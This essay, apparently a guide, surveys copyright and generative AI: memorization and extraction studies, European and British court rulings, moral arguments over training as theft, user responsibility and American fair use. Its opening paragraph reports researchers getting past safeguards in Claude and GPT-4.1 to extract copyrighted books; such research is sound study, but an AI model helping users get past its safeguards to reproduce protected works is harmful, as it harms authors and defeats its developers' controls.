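Companies that sell chatbots add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, most of which Llama was known to have memorized heavily, and counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words in the right order. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok.

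Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less, and the attempt on a novel from July 2025, included as a control, recovered nothing. Each figure comes from the best single run, and settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now old, but the study shows that extraction was possible from products on sale at the time, which is enough to refute any general claim that commercial models cannot reproduce books.

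Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, prompted models with plot summaries from 81 copyrighted books. The ordinary version of GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. After further training on other novels, GPT-4o and two other models copied much more, sometimes over 460 words in a row. By the team's count, the retrained models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books.

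Cooper, who also worked on the two studies above, rejects that last figure. It counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in any novel. The plot summaries may also have given the models some of the books' wording. Liu and colleagues subtracted overlaps with the prompt and reported comparisons with unrelated books, but their own breakdown supports much of the criticism. When they retrained models on one author and tested them on others, 77 percent of the matching text came from runs of five to nine words, and less than 6 percent from runs of 50 or more.

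The long runs are better evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. Runs of 50 words or more covered 69 percent of *Coraline*. Further training on other books can therefore make a model output copied text that the ordinary product doesn't, so a company's assurance about its own chatbot doesn't cover a writing app built on a retrained version.

### What ordinary use turns up

These studies all tried to get the tools to produce copies. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) instead tested chatbots with 3,696 everyday requests, such as a travel post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee. The researchers then searched a large copy of the web for strings of at least 50 characters that matched the answers exactly. These matches made up between 7 and 15 percent of the chatbots' text.

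Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Creative writing had the least overlap, and explanatory writing had three to ten times as much. For prompts from a short-story forum, half of the answers had no 50-character match.

People doing the same kinds of writing usually copied less than the models, and the typical human text had no match. But the worst cases of copying were human, because some film reviewers had plagiarised outright. The study checked models from 2024 against a copy of the web that ended in March 2022, so it would have missed copying from later pages and from books that were never online.

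A writer who asks a chatbot for an original story is therefore unlikely to receive a long copied passage. Asking for a famous song or a named character is much riskier, because such material probably appeared many times in the training data.

There is less evidence about music, because few developers measure memorization. The developers of YuE, an open song generator, did measure it. *YuE* (2025) compared 1,200 training songs with the music that the model generated from them and found much less similarity than between known cover versions. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) notes that the developers reported only the spread of similarity scores, without a listening test or a threshold for calling an output a copy. The comparison would also have missed copying from other training songs.

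### Whether the model is itself a copy

If a model's weights legally count as containing a copy of a novel, the developer may infringe copyright by making the model, even if nobody ever extracts the novel. Anyone who downloads those weights also copies the novel. An illustrator who runs Stable Diffusion on her own computer therefore has more reason to care whether its weights contain copies than one who uses it through a website.

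The Munich Regional Court has twice found that a model can contain copies, both times in cases brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court held on 11 November 2025 that memorizing song lyrics in a model can amount to reproducing them, according to RAUE (2026), GEMA's law firm. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted on 19 August 2026 that this decision was under appeal.

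*GEMA v. Suno*, which the Munich Regional Court decided on 31 July 2026, concerned a music generator and six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA sued over the compositions, not the recordings or the lyrics. Suno did not dispute that it had trained version 3 of its model on the songs. It argued, as CMS reports, that the outputs were mainly due to GEMA's own prompts, but the court disagreed. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that relatively simple prompts had made the model reproduce the songs, and that the court held that the European exception for text and data mining (automated analysis) does not cover memorization.

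The 143-page judgment includes the judges' own musical analysis, according to PPC Land. The judges also rejected Suno's defence of fair use under American law, and ordered the company to stop storing the six songs in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Reed Smith noted after the ruling that it was not yet final and that Suno could appeal.

GEMA's statement, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, presents the decision as confirming that AI companies need a licence for GEMA's repertoire. Morrison Foerster reads it more narrowly, as applying when a model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. That reading fits the facts better, and it leaves open how the law treats a songwriter whose work the model cannot reproduce.

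London's High Court reached the opposite result for images on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also abandoned its copyright claim over outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court still had to decide whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely its model, Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). According to Mills & Reeve's summary, the model's outputs may be nearly identical to training images, but the model doesn't store those images.

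In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because she thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells list the appeal as pending. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Taylor Wessing (2026) expect a Getty win to affect only the downloadable version of the model, since the web version runs on servers abroad.

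The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. In Munich, the model had reproduced the songs. In London, Getty was no longer pursuing a copyright claim over outputs, and the judge's finding concerned Getty's pictures, not the 109 that Nasr and colleagues recovered. But the courts' reasoning still conflicts. The Munich court treated easy extraction as evidence that the model contained a copy, while the London court accepted that outputs could be nearly identical to training images but still found that the model stored no copies.

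Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily a work comes out. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* and probably none of *Sandman Slim*. Works that come out once in 1,000 attempts are harder. Nobody would say that the other 999 answers were already stored in the model, which suggests that the copy wasn't either, and that the software makes it on the spot. Against this, the memorized answer might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the others has one in 100 million, so it isn't just one possibility among many. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the law would find no copy in such cases. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients in July 2026.)

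This approach fits the technical evidence better than a single answer for every model and work. But it also means, awkwardly, that a new extraction method could make a lawful model infringing without any change to its weights.

When Lemley and Cooper wrote, in the summer of 2026, no American court had decided whether a model is itself a copy. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists allege that image generators contain compressed copies of their work. A federal judge in California dismissed an early version of that claim in 2023, but in August 2024 he let their amended copyright claims proceed against Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies.

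*Disney v. Midjourney*, which Disney and Universal filed in June 2025, is more about outputs. The studios allege that a short request for Darth Vader or a Minion returns a polished picture of the character. Midjourney's defence is fair use. Most of what the studios object to would not have counted as a copy in the 2023 study, because their complaint is about characters rather than particular film frames.

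### Checking an output before using it

To check text output, a user can search in quotation marks for several distinctive phrases of eight or ten words. If one matches, she can compare the surrounding passage. Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for concluding that a model memorized a text, provided the prompt didn't supply the words. A shorter passage can still infringe copyright, and so can one with a few words changed.

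A web search can miss passages copied from books. Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted and failed to find about 61 percent of them, including 90 percent of those longer than 150 words. It therefore makes sense to search for fiction in a book search engine too.

For pictures, the equivalent is a reverse image search, followed by a side-by-side comparison of composition, pose and detail. The user should also ask whether the picture shows a recognizable character, because a new pose won't remove that problem. If the prompt named an artist, a title or a character, she can try again without the name. (Imitating an artist's style without copying a work is a separate question.)

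Running the same prompt again can help too, since near-identical results suggest memorization. But a few repeats without a match are only weak evidence against it. Suppose a picture comes back in 2 percent of attempts, the lowest rate that Nasr and colleagues' method would have flagged. A user who already has one copy and generates eight more pictures has only about a 15 percent chance (1 − 0.98^8) of seeing it again.

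Songs are the hardest to check. Most of the detectors that *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* reviews respond to the sound of a particular recording, so they can miss a familiar melody when the singer and arrangement are new. A listener who knows the genre may be better at recognizing the melody.

These checks work best for famous works, which models are also most likely to memorize. They work less well for somebody like Holm. If a magazine editor receives a generated picture of a heron and the search engine has never indexed Holm's website, the search will find nothing, even if the picture copies her drawing line for line.

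If the editor finds a close match, she should leave the picture out unless the owner gives permission. She should also record the prompt, the output and the version of the tool, because the match is evidence about that version and the next one may behave differently. If she finds no close match, that result applies only to the picture she checked.

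## Deciding whether copying without permission is theft, and whether users share the blame

A developer may have copied all 400 of Holm's drawings without asking, even if its generator never returns anything close to her heron. Whether that copying wronged her is a moral question that the law doesn't settle, because the law can permit something unfair or forbid something harmless. The judges in Munich and London disagreed about what a model contains, but Holm's complaint is about the copying and doesn't depend on which court was right.

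Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, sympathises with people who refuse generative models on ethical grounds but finds their arguments hard to judge, because they don't state their system of ethics. Writing out the premises helps. Critics of training argue from labour, consent and exploitation, and each argument depends mainly on one premise.

### Theft of labour

In *AI Art is Theft*, philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) considers what "art theft" could mean. A 2023 open letter from artists, journalists and academics called image generators "effectively the greatest art heist in history". Taken literally, this is false because no artist lost a picture. Plagiarism, or taking credit for somebody else's work, fits outputs that duplicate training images, but Goetze considers these uncommon. The protesters' main complaint is about labour. One digital artist compared developers to people who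 send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without asking, then deliver it to bakers. Even if the bread is good, the farmer grew the wheat and has rent to pay.

Goetze builds this into an argument with the help of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are open to everybody mixes her labour with them and comes to own the result.
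3. Artists work on such materials (language, stories, techniques), so they own their pictures.
4. Taking what a person owns and making something from it without permission is theft.
5. Developers took artists' pictures and made models from them without permission.
6. Therefore developers committed theft.

Some philosophers reject the second premise. Robert Nozick thought it was unclear what "mixing" labour with a thing means, and Goetze leaves that dispute aside. Others say Locke meant property as a reward for the pains of work, whereas drawing is a pleasure. Goetze answers that plenty of people enjoy physical work too, and nobody thinks they lose the right to their crops because of it.

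The fourth premise is the important one. A farmer whose wheat is taken can't sell it or bake with it, but Holm still has her drawings and can sell prints. Copying therefore lacks the harm that makes ordinary theft serious, though it can still be wrong. If a student secretly copies a classmate's notes, the classmate keeps the notes but can reasonably complain that the student didn't have permission. Goetze accepts this, and ends by treating theft as using, without consent, something that another person has a claim to own.

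On that definition, the fourth premise counts far too many people as thieves. Suppose Holm learned to draw animals by filling sketchbooks with copies from living illustrators' books. She took what they owned and made a career from it without contacting any of them. Goetze agrees that a theory that made her a thief would be unacceptable. The labour argument is therefore insufficient without some difference between what Holm did and what the developer did.

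Owning a drawing may also give an artist fewer rights than the argument assumes. Holm can stop people from selling prints of her fox, but not from measuring its proportions. *Fair Learning* (Lemley and Casey, 2021) defends machine learning on roughly these grounds. It argues that people often copy a work to get at the ideas in it, which nobody owns, and that most training is like this. For example, a system that learns to recognise stop signs needs photographs of them, but not for the photographer's lighting. This argument is convincing for stop signs but much less so for image generators, whose customers want good lighting. The paper, published before the release of Stable Diffusion or ChatGPT, partly concedes the point by calling a system trained to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande a tougher case.

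### The comparison with a student

Defenders of training often say that a model learns from art the way a student does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warns that restricting training would endanger learning "by anyone".

The comparison leaves out the developer. Holm herself learns from the pictures she copies into her sketchbook, whereas a company's staff copy pictures to train a model and end up with a product. A closer comparison would be a publisher that photocopies ten thousand drawings to write a drawing manual. Most people would expect the publisher to ask permission if the manual reprinted the drawings, but probably not if it contained only general advice about ears and paws, even though the publisher needed the photocopies to write it. A model that has memorized nothing of Holm's resembles the manual of general advice.

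Critics reply that a model differs from a student in purpose, speed and scale. Commercial purpose is a weak reason to treat them differently, because Holm also studied other illustrators so that she could sell pictures, and nobody holds that against her.

Speed and scale are better candidates. Suppose a student needs three years to learn Holm's manner and can then paint 150 pictures a year. Holm has gained one competitor, who must also earn a living and may move on to other subjects. A generator can supply 150 pictures in an afternoon, and for every customer at once. Goetze calls this perhaps the most significant difference between the two kinds of borrowing. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* also relies on it in proposing a separate right over AI training.

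But doing a permissible thing many times doesn't automatically make it wrong. Search engine companies copy the web on a similar scale, and few artists call that theft, partly because search results send visitors to their sites. Scale matters mainly as evidence about what artists agreed to. They let strangers study their work when the strangers were human, slow and fairly few. A village might let anyone pick apples from the churchyard tree without stating a limit, because it had never needed one, but nobody would think the custom covered a firm with a harvesting machine.

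The analogy is imperfect because copying a drawing doesn't use it up, as eating an apple does. But paid work may run out. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze admits that this condition doesn't apply directly to pictures, but argues that generators violate its purpose by stifling competition. Testing whether they stifle competition requires evidence about incomes, which philosophy can't provide.

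Two recent philosophers try to distinguish a student's learning from a model's training by appealing to what a person is. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarises an argument by James McIntyre, which imagines that creators have a right, as strong as a patent, to control every use of their work. A student's freedom of thought would usually outweigh such a right, but a model has no freedom of thought to weigh against it. This would separate the two cases, but McIntyre doubts that creators have so strong a right to begin with.

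Bozenhard proposes that artists bear "inspirational responsibility". If Holm borrows too much from a rival, the rival can ask her why, and she can explain herself, apologise or take the blame. A model can do none of this. The obvious objection is that the developer's staff can do these things. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread so widely that there is too much of it to be useful. This reply seems weak, because anyone can reasonably ask a company why it chose a shadow library. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea.

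None of these differences on its own makes training theft, but the difference in scale is a reason to look closely at what artists permitted.

### Consent, credit and payment

The consent argument doesn't need Locke:

1. Someone who shares her work allows the uses that people in that setting normally expect.
2. Any other use requires her permission.
3. Artists who posted pictures expected people to look at them and learn from them, and did not expect companies to train generators on them.
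4. Developers trained generators on the pictures without asking.
5. Therefore developers wronged the artists.

Goetze avoids calling Holm a thief because her sketchbooks fall under the first premise, while the generator falls under the second. Goetze compares training to how social media companies invited people to share news with friends, then used that news to target advertisements.

Artists do have fairly precise expectations of this sort. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) records the views of queer artists, some of whom called training "stealing" or "theft". They also distinguished tracing somebody's drawing from drawing over a publicly available "base", an outline that an artist posts for others to draw over. The physical act is the same, but the artist who posts a base has given permission. Mantia argues in *Training AI* (2024) that "public" on the web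 means free to access, not free to use, and adds that people constantly post work they don't own, so the person who gives permission to use a picture may not be the artist.

The third premise is safest for work that artists posted before image generators became well known in 2022. Anyone who posts a drawing today knows that a crawler may take it. But expecting that doesn't mean agreeing to it, and some creators have refused in writing. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes notices that forbid AI training, which appear on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels. These notices probably lack legal force, but they matter morally because a developer that uses such a book can't say it assumed the author wouldn't mind.

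The second premise is too broad. A critic may quote a novel to ridicule it, and a scholar may count how often picture books show girls indoors. Neither needs the author's permission, even though the author might hate the use. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025), giovanh discusses the "learning right" that some rightsholders want, which would allow an owner to let people see a work but forbid them to use it in making anything new. Such a right would stop Holm as well as the generator.

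A narrower premise avoids this. Permission is necessary when a use falls outside what people expect and turns someone's work into raw material for a product that can replace them. Critics and scholars then don't need permission, and neither do students, whose learning everyone expects, but the developer of a commercial image generator does. Some models are also acceptable under this premise, such as a tool that only writes descriptions of museum prints, because it doesn't replace any illustrator. The drawback is that the case for requiring consent now depends on the value claim and on what people expect, which could change.

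Lemley and Casey object that asking permission is impossible. A training set can hold millions of works with thousands of owners, so a right to refuse would mean in practice that nobody could train at all. This objection is weaker now that training data is being licensed. EFF, which thinks training is lawful without a licence, describes a $2.5 billion market in these licences. But the sellers it names are the *Wall Street Journal* and Reddit, and Reddit's users wrote most of what Reddit sells. An illustrator with a small website is still hard to reach. Even so, being unable to reach an owner doesn't give a developer permission, just as a film crew that can't trace the owner of a house may not film inside it.

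*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) suggests that representatives could give or refuse consent on behalf of a group, as works councils do for employees in some European countries. This would make asking easier, but it would also bind members who disagree, and creators do disagree about training. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) all agreed that training on copyrighted creative work needs consent and compensation. The author of Creative Bloq's *Call me a traitor but I don't mind AI being trained* found out that Meta had used a pirated copy of their book and didn't mind the training, but one author's acceptance doesn't resolve other authors' complaints.

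Neither credit nor payment replaces consent. The governance paper finds that creators' wishes about credit are mixed. An artist who dislikes a generator may not want her name attached to it. Somebody who borrows a neighbour's car without asking has still taken it, even if they leave £20 on the seat as payment.

This is the strongest argument against training, at least for creators who refused to let their work be used or had no reason to expect that it would be. "Use without permission" is more accurate than "theft", which is too strong. "Theft" fits better where a company downloaded a pirated novel it could have bought, because it avoided the price that other readers had to pay.

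### Exploitation and free riding

A critic can grant that Holm lost nothing and still think the bargain unfair:

1. Developers gain a great deal from creators' work.
2. They pay for everything else they need and could pay for this.
3. It is wrong to take a large gain from the work of less powerful people and give them nothing in return.
4. Therefore developers wrong creators.

Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, addresses the second premise. It argues that AI companies pay engineers, chip makers and power companies without anyone calling this a threat to competition, and that only authors are told their right to negotiate is a problem.

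People usually answer by disputing the third premise, on the grounds that everyone gains from culture without paying for it. Holm's foxes in waistcoats belong to a tradition much older than she is, and she owes nobody a fee for using it. *Kinds of stealing* (Seth's Blog, 2025) describes how the novelist Harry Harrison spent a year on a thriller about a deadly virus from space. A few days before he was due to deliver it, Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* came out and became a bestseller. Neither man had copied the other. Ideas come from a common stock, and two people can use the same one.

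*A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the idea of a common stock against the developers. It calls scraping a "digital enclosure of the cultural commons", comparing it to landowners fencing off shared fields. This is hard to reconcile with the labour argument, because scraping Holm's drawings encloses a commons only if they belong to everyone rather than to her. In that case she has no better claim on the model than anybody else, and the remedy would be public, perhaps a tax or a duty to release the weights.

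The two ideas are consistent only if artists share their work on the understanding that borrowers also give something back. Holm's own pictures, for example, are available for the next student to learn from. A company gives back very little if it keeps its model's weights private. Releasing them does give something back, though perhaps not what illustrators were hoping for.

Goetze prefers to rely on John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who held that inequalities in money and opportunity are just only if they benefit the worst off. On this view, image generators are unjust because they take opportunities from badly paid artists and enrich large companies. One counterpoint is that a parish newsletter that could never have paid Holm now has pictures. The bigger problem is that Goetze's conclusion doesn't depend on the copying, since Goetze says the unfair distribution would persist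 even if developers paid royalties. The argument may well show an injustice, but one that results from automation rather than theft.

EFF agrees that creators have "a legitimate gripe" but argues that wider copyright wouldn't help them. It expects licensing requirements to shut out small developers and strengthen the largest ones, without protecting any jobs. This is plausible, because if the law gave Holm a right over training, a publisher could require her to sign it away in its standard contract. But even if a new property right would make things worse, developers may still have treated Holm badly.

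Khan (2025), in *The great intellectual property paradox*, points out that some people who condemn AI training also defend the piracy of academic books. They contradict themselves if their principle is that copying without permission is theft, but not if they object to rich companies profiting from poorer people's work. In that case, "exploitation" would be a more honest word than "theft".

### Imitating a style

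Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, users found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, improved their pictures. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and other artists say they lost commissions as a result. Stability AI disabled the use of his name after he objected publicly.

Inventing a style shouldn't give an artist control over it. Artists have always copied one another's styles, and a rule against it would restrict every beginner. Holm can't reasonably claim loose ink outlines as hers. If imitating a style is wrong in itself, it is just as wrong for someone painting by hand as for someone using AI.

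Some uses of an artist's style are wrong for other reasons, such as deception. Trolls had already edited the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's comics to include racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that she hadn't drawn them. A generator that mimics her makes this kind of harassment quicker, and it is wrong because the result is passed off as hers. It is also wrong to use an artist's name to replace her. If a publisher types "in the style of Ruta Holm" because Holm quoted £900 for the job, it is using the reputation and portfolio of the person it decided not to hire. People would also think badly of a publisher that hired a human to imitate her for the same reason.

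*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a test that can help decide how strong one person's claim is. The test is whether an output depends essentially on a particular work, which can be checked, for instance, by seeing whether models trained without that work produce similar results. If they produce the same watercolour fox, Holm's contribution was not essential. The test works less well for style. Removing one of her drawings from the training data would hardly change what the model does with her name, so a work-by-work test would probably find no dependence, even though removing all 400 might leave the name meaningless. It is therefore better to test for style by removing an artist's whole portfolio.

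### Whether the user does wrong

Even if a developer wronged Holm by training on her drawings without permission, a customer who types a prompt three years later has not copied any of them. *AI Art is Theft* is mostly about the developers, so blaming the customer requires a further argument. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that it is unjust to hold users strictly liable when a model reproduces a work and they had no way to avoid it. That argument concerns accidental copies in the output. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for supporting a tool, because users can often find out roughly how it was built.

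**Funding the developer.** Subscriptions help pay for the next round of training. Companies respond to large numbers of customers, and each subscriber adds to that number, so one person's choice can make a difference. If a developer would license one more collection of drawings for every 10,000 people who left over the issue, each departure has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of tipping the decision. The expected effect is small, but leaving is also only a small inconvenience if another tool would do.

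This argument can easily be taken too far. Large companies in many industries have underpaid staff or overcharged customers, and a person who refused to deal with any of them would struggle to buy food. It is reasonable to draw the line by how central the wrong is to the product, whether it is still going on, and how hard it would be to go elsewhere. Image generators do badly on the first test because they could not exist without their training data, whereas a supermarket could pay its cleaners properly and remain the same supermarket.

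**Benefiting from an injustice.** In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, the philosopher Daniel Butt defends the "beneficiary pays" principle, which holds that people can acquire a duty to lessen or put right the effects of someone else's wrongdoing simply because they benefited from it, even involuntarily. In his main example, a woman leaves a gardener £1,000 and a note asking for her hedge to be clipped into a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, so the gardener clips her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had meant to order the same peacock from the same gardener at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted, with the cash still set aside, and the woman explains what happened. Butt thinks he should give her the money, but reports that audiences split sharply on this.

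People who choose to use a generator are arguably in a worse position than the man with the peacock, who never sought his benefit. Butt's principle allows for the view that actively accepting such benefits is worse. But two of its limits protect users. The duty normally arises when the wrongdoer can't pay, and most AI developers are solvent. It also ends once the victim is no longer worse off, so somebody has to know who the victims are and what they lost. If a user divided a $240 annual subscription equally among a billion training images, Holm would get about a hundredth of a cent for her 400 drawings.

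The principle also doesn't require anyone to stop using the tool. Butt says explicitly that giving up a benefit matters only if it helps reduce the effects of the wrong, and cancelling a subscription sends nothing to Holm. Commissioning a drawing from her, or giving to an illustrators' hardship fund, would do more. Critics ask why a user should help these victims in particular when other people may need the money more. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, answers that innocent beneficiaries may have an extra reason to help them. This claim is modest, which is probably appropriate here. In an earlier paper, *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt (2007) argues that people ought to actively investigate where their advantages come from, which for users would mean at least reading the developer's filing.

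**Taking part in a collective wrong.** The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes his main example, the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. A thousand aircraft started a firestorm, and 999 would have killed the same number of people, so each airman could truthfully say that he changed nothing. Levine wouldn't accuse each of them of homicide, but thinks they owe something that a person who stayed at home doesn't, such as regret and an honest account of what they did.

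*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) treats intentional participation as the threshold for complicity. Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) deals separately with people who assist a wrong without aiming at it, and with people whose uncoordinated choices together cause harm. Most users belong in one of those two groups, because they didn't join a project to scrape the web and would be just as happy with a generator trained on licensed pictures. A subscriber to an image generator is in much the same position as someone the book mentions, who buys a table made of wood from a cleared rainforest.

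But a user who uploads other people's drawings for a generator to imitate has joined in the taking. Midjourney says it trains on customers' data, so a customer who knowingly supplies such drawings may also be helping to build the next version.

**Breaking solidarity** is a ground for blame that applies mainly to creators. When illustrators refuse a tool together to seek better terms, a colleague who uses it to undercut them weakens the refusal, much as a worker who crosses a picket line weakens a strike. Writers can take this sort of collective action through the refusal notices in novels. Whether training was theft matters less here, because people can owe loyalty to colleagues in a dispute even if they think those colleagues overstate their case.

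However, solidarity requires an actual common position. Creative Bloq's contributor expected to be called a traitor, but an author doesn't betray an agreement that she never joined and that many of her colleagues reject. The duty is stronger in a small group whose members have discussed the matter and depend on one another for work. A museum curator who has never sold a drawing should treat illustrators fairly but has little duty of solidarity with them.

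### Three cases

Suppose a freelance cover designer pays $20 a month for an image generator whose developer admits to training it on unlicensed work. She sells the results to publishers who used to hire illustrators. All the grounds for blame except intentional participation apply to her to some degree. She funds the developer, profits from the training, and competes with colleagues who have asked her not to. If a licensed tool or a human illustrator would serve her nearly as well, it is wrong for her to keep using the generator. This is more like buying shirts from a firm known to cheat its machinists than like stealing shirts, and how serious it is depends on whether, and how badly, the developer wronged anyone.

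Her brother downloads Stable Diffusion and runs it on his own computer. He pays nothing, and the developers will never learn what he makes. At most, his download adds a little to the model's popularity, and boycotting a file that already exists puts very little pressure on anyone. He still benefits from training on images that were used without asking their makers, so he has some reason to give something back.

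Then he collects Holm's 400 drawings and trains the model further on them so that it will draw like her. He is now copying without asking, and he can't say there were too many owners to contact, because Holm is the only one and her email address is on the website. If he sells the pictures, he does to her on purpose what the original developer may have done without ever hearing of her. This is the clearest wrong in anything the brother and sister do, and it involves no payment to an AI company.

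A father uses a free web generator to make a dragon for his daughter's bedroom wall. He would never have commissioned one, so no artist loses a sale, and he doesn't pretend to have painted it. The company may learn something from his prompt or count him among its users, which gives him a slight reason to choose a tool with better-sourced training data. Little else seems to count against him. If he pays $20 a month for the generator, though, he funds its developer as much as the cover designer does, even if the picture is only for his home.

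His position also changes if he shares or sells the dragon picture. If he posts it on an illustrators' forum that has asked its members not to post generated pictures, he breaks the other members' trust. If he sells fifty prints at a convention, near someone who paints dragons for a living, he competes with her.

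## Deciding whether training is lawful in the United States

Copyright law applies country by country, so American law governs Holm's complaint only if the developer copied her drawings on computers in the United States. If it did, the developer would almost certainly claim fair use as its defence.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 suits as of 29 August 2026. A month earlier, a table by the law professor Contreras (2026) listed only three rulings on whether training was fair use, all about text. In September an appeals court upheld one of the three. Most of the law is therefore still unsettled, and the rulings so far depend heavily on the facts of each case.

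### Applying the four factors to an image generator

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to show that the four factors favour it on balance.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court asked whether a use adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. Lawyers call this transformative use. The Court applied this test more strictly in 2023, in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. Although the portrait looked quite different from the photograph, both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, so the first factor favoured Goldsmith.

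With training, a lot depends on how broadly the judge describes the purpose. A judge could accurately say that a generator is trained to find statistical patterns in a billion pictures, which is nothing like Holm's purpose of illustrating children's books. The judge could also accurately say that the same generator is trained to supply publishers with illustrations, which is exactly her purpose.

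The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, so Holm's foxes in waistcoats would get more than a bus timetable. This factor usually favours artists and novelists but rarely decides a case.

The third factor is how much of the work the developer copied. Training copies all of it, but this can still be lawful because judges ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose and how much of it reached the public. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of whole books for a search engine that showed readers only snippets. The tests for reproduction matter here because a generator that returns Holm's heron line for line is in a weaker position than one that returns nothing recognizable.

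The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work or on its value. The obvious harm is that people take copies from the tool instead of buying the original. Creators also argue that they lose the licence fee the developer would otherwise have paid. This argument is circular, because Holm has lost a fee only if the law required the developer to pay one, which is what the court must decide. Judges therefore tend to disregard lost fees when the use is transformative. But in 1994 the federal appeals court in New York counted them against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles when publishers already had a working system for selling permission.

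A third possible harm is market dilution, in which many new works reduce sales of older ones without copying them. Judges disagree about whether this counts as a harm under the law.

*AI training copyright infringement and fair use* (Sookman, 2025) notes that the first and fourth fair use factors weigh most heavily. Because judges don't simply count the factors, a developer can win two of them and still lose the case.

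### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: fair training, unfair library

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz* in June 2025. He looked at each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately, although Anthropic wanted him to treat its pirated downloads and its scans of purchased books as one project with one purpose, training.

Alsup found training "exceedingly transformative". In his view, Anthropic had copied the books to build something that writes new text, much as a person reads to become a writer. The books' creative nature counted against the company, but the other three fair use factors favoured it. The authors had warned that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He added that the case would have been different if Claude's outputs had infringed.

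Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed the paper copy and did not share the digital file, so it only replaced one copy with another.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic kept the files indefinitely, even when it had decided not to train on them, and every download replaced a purchase. He wrote that buying a copy of a book later would not excuse Anthropic for "the theft" of the earlier one. So a federal judge has used the protesters' word, but only for the acquisition claim, and on the consent claim he found that Anthropic hadn't needed permission to train.

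He also doubted that a developer could ever justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought one, even if it used the file only for training and then deleted it. That remark did not decide the case, because Anthropic had kept its files. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the litigation against OpenAI, the copyright scholar Sag (2026) rejects treating a developer's use of unsavoury sources as a distinct use and argues that it belongs under the fourth fair-use factor. If other judges agree with Sag, a pirated source might count against a developer without causing it to lose the case.

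### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup then allowed a few authors to bring a class action over the downloads, suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic settled before trial for roughly $3,100 a title before legal fees, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Authors generally share the money with their publishers. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates final approval to July 2026.

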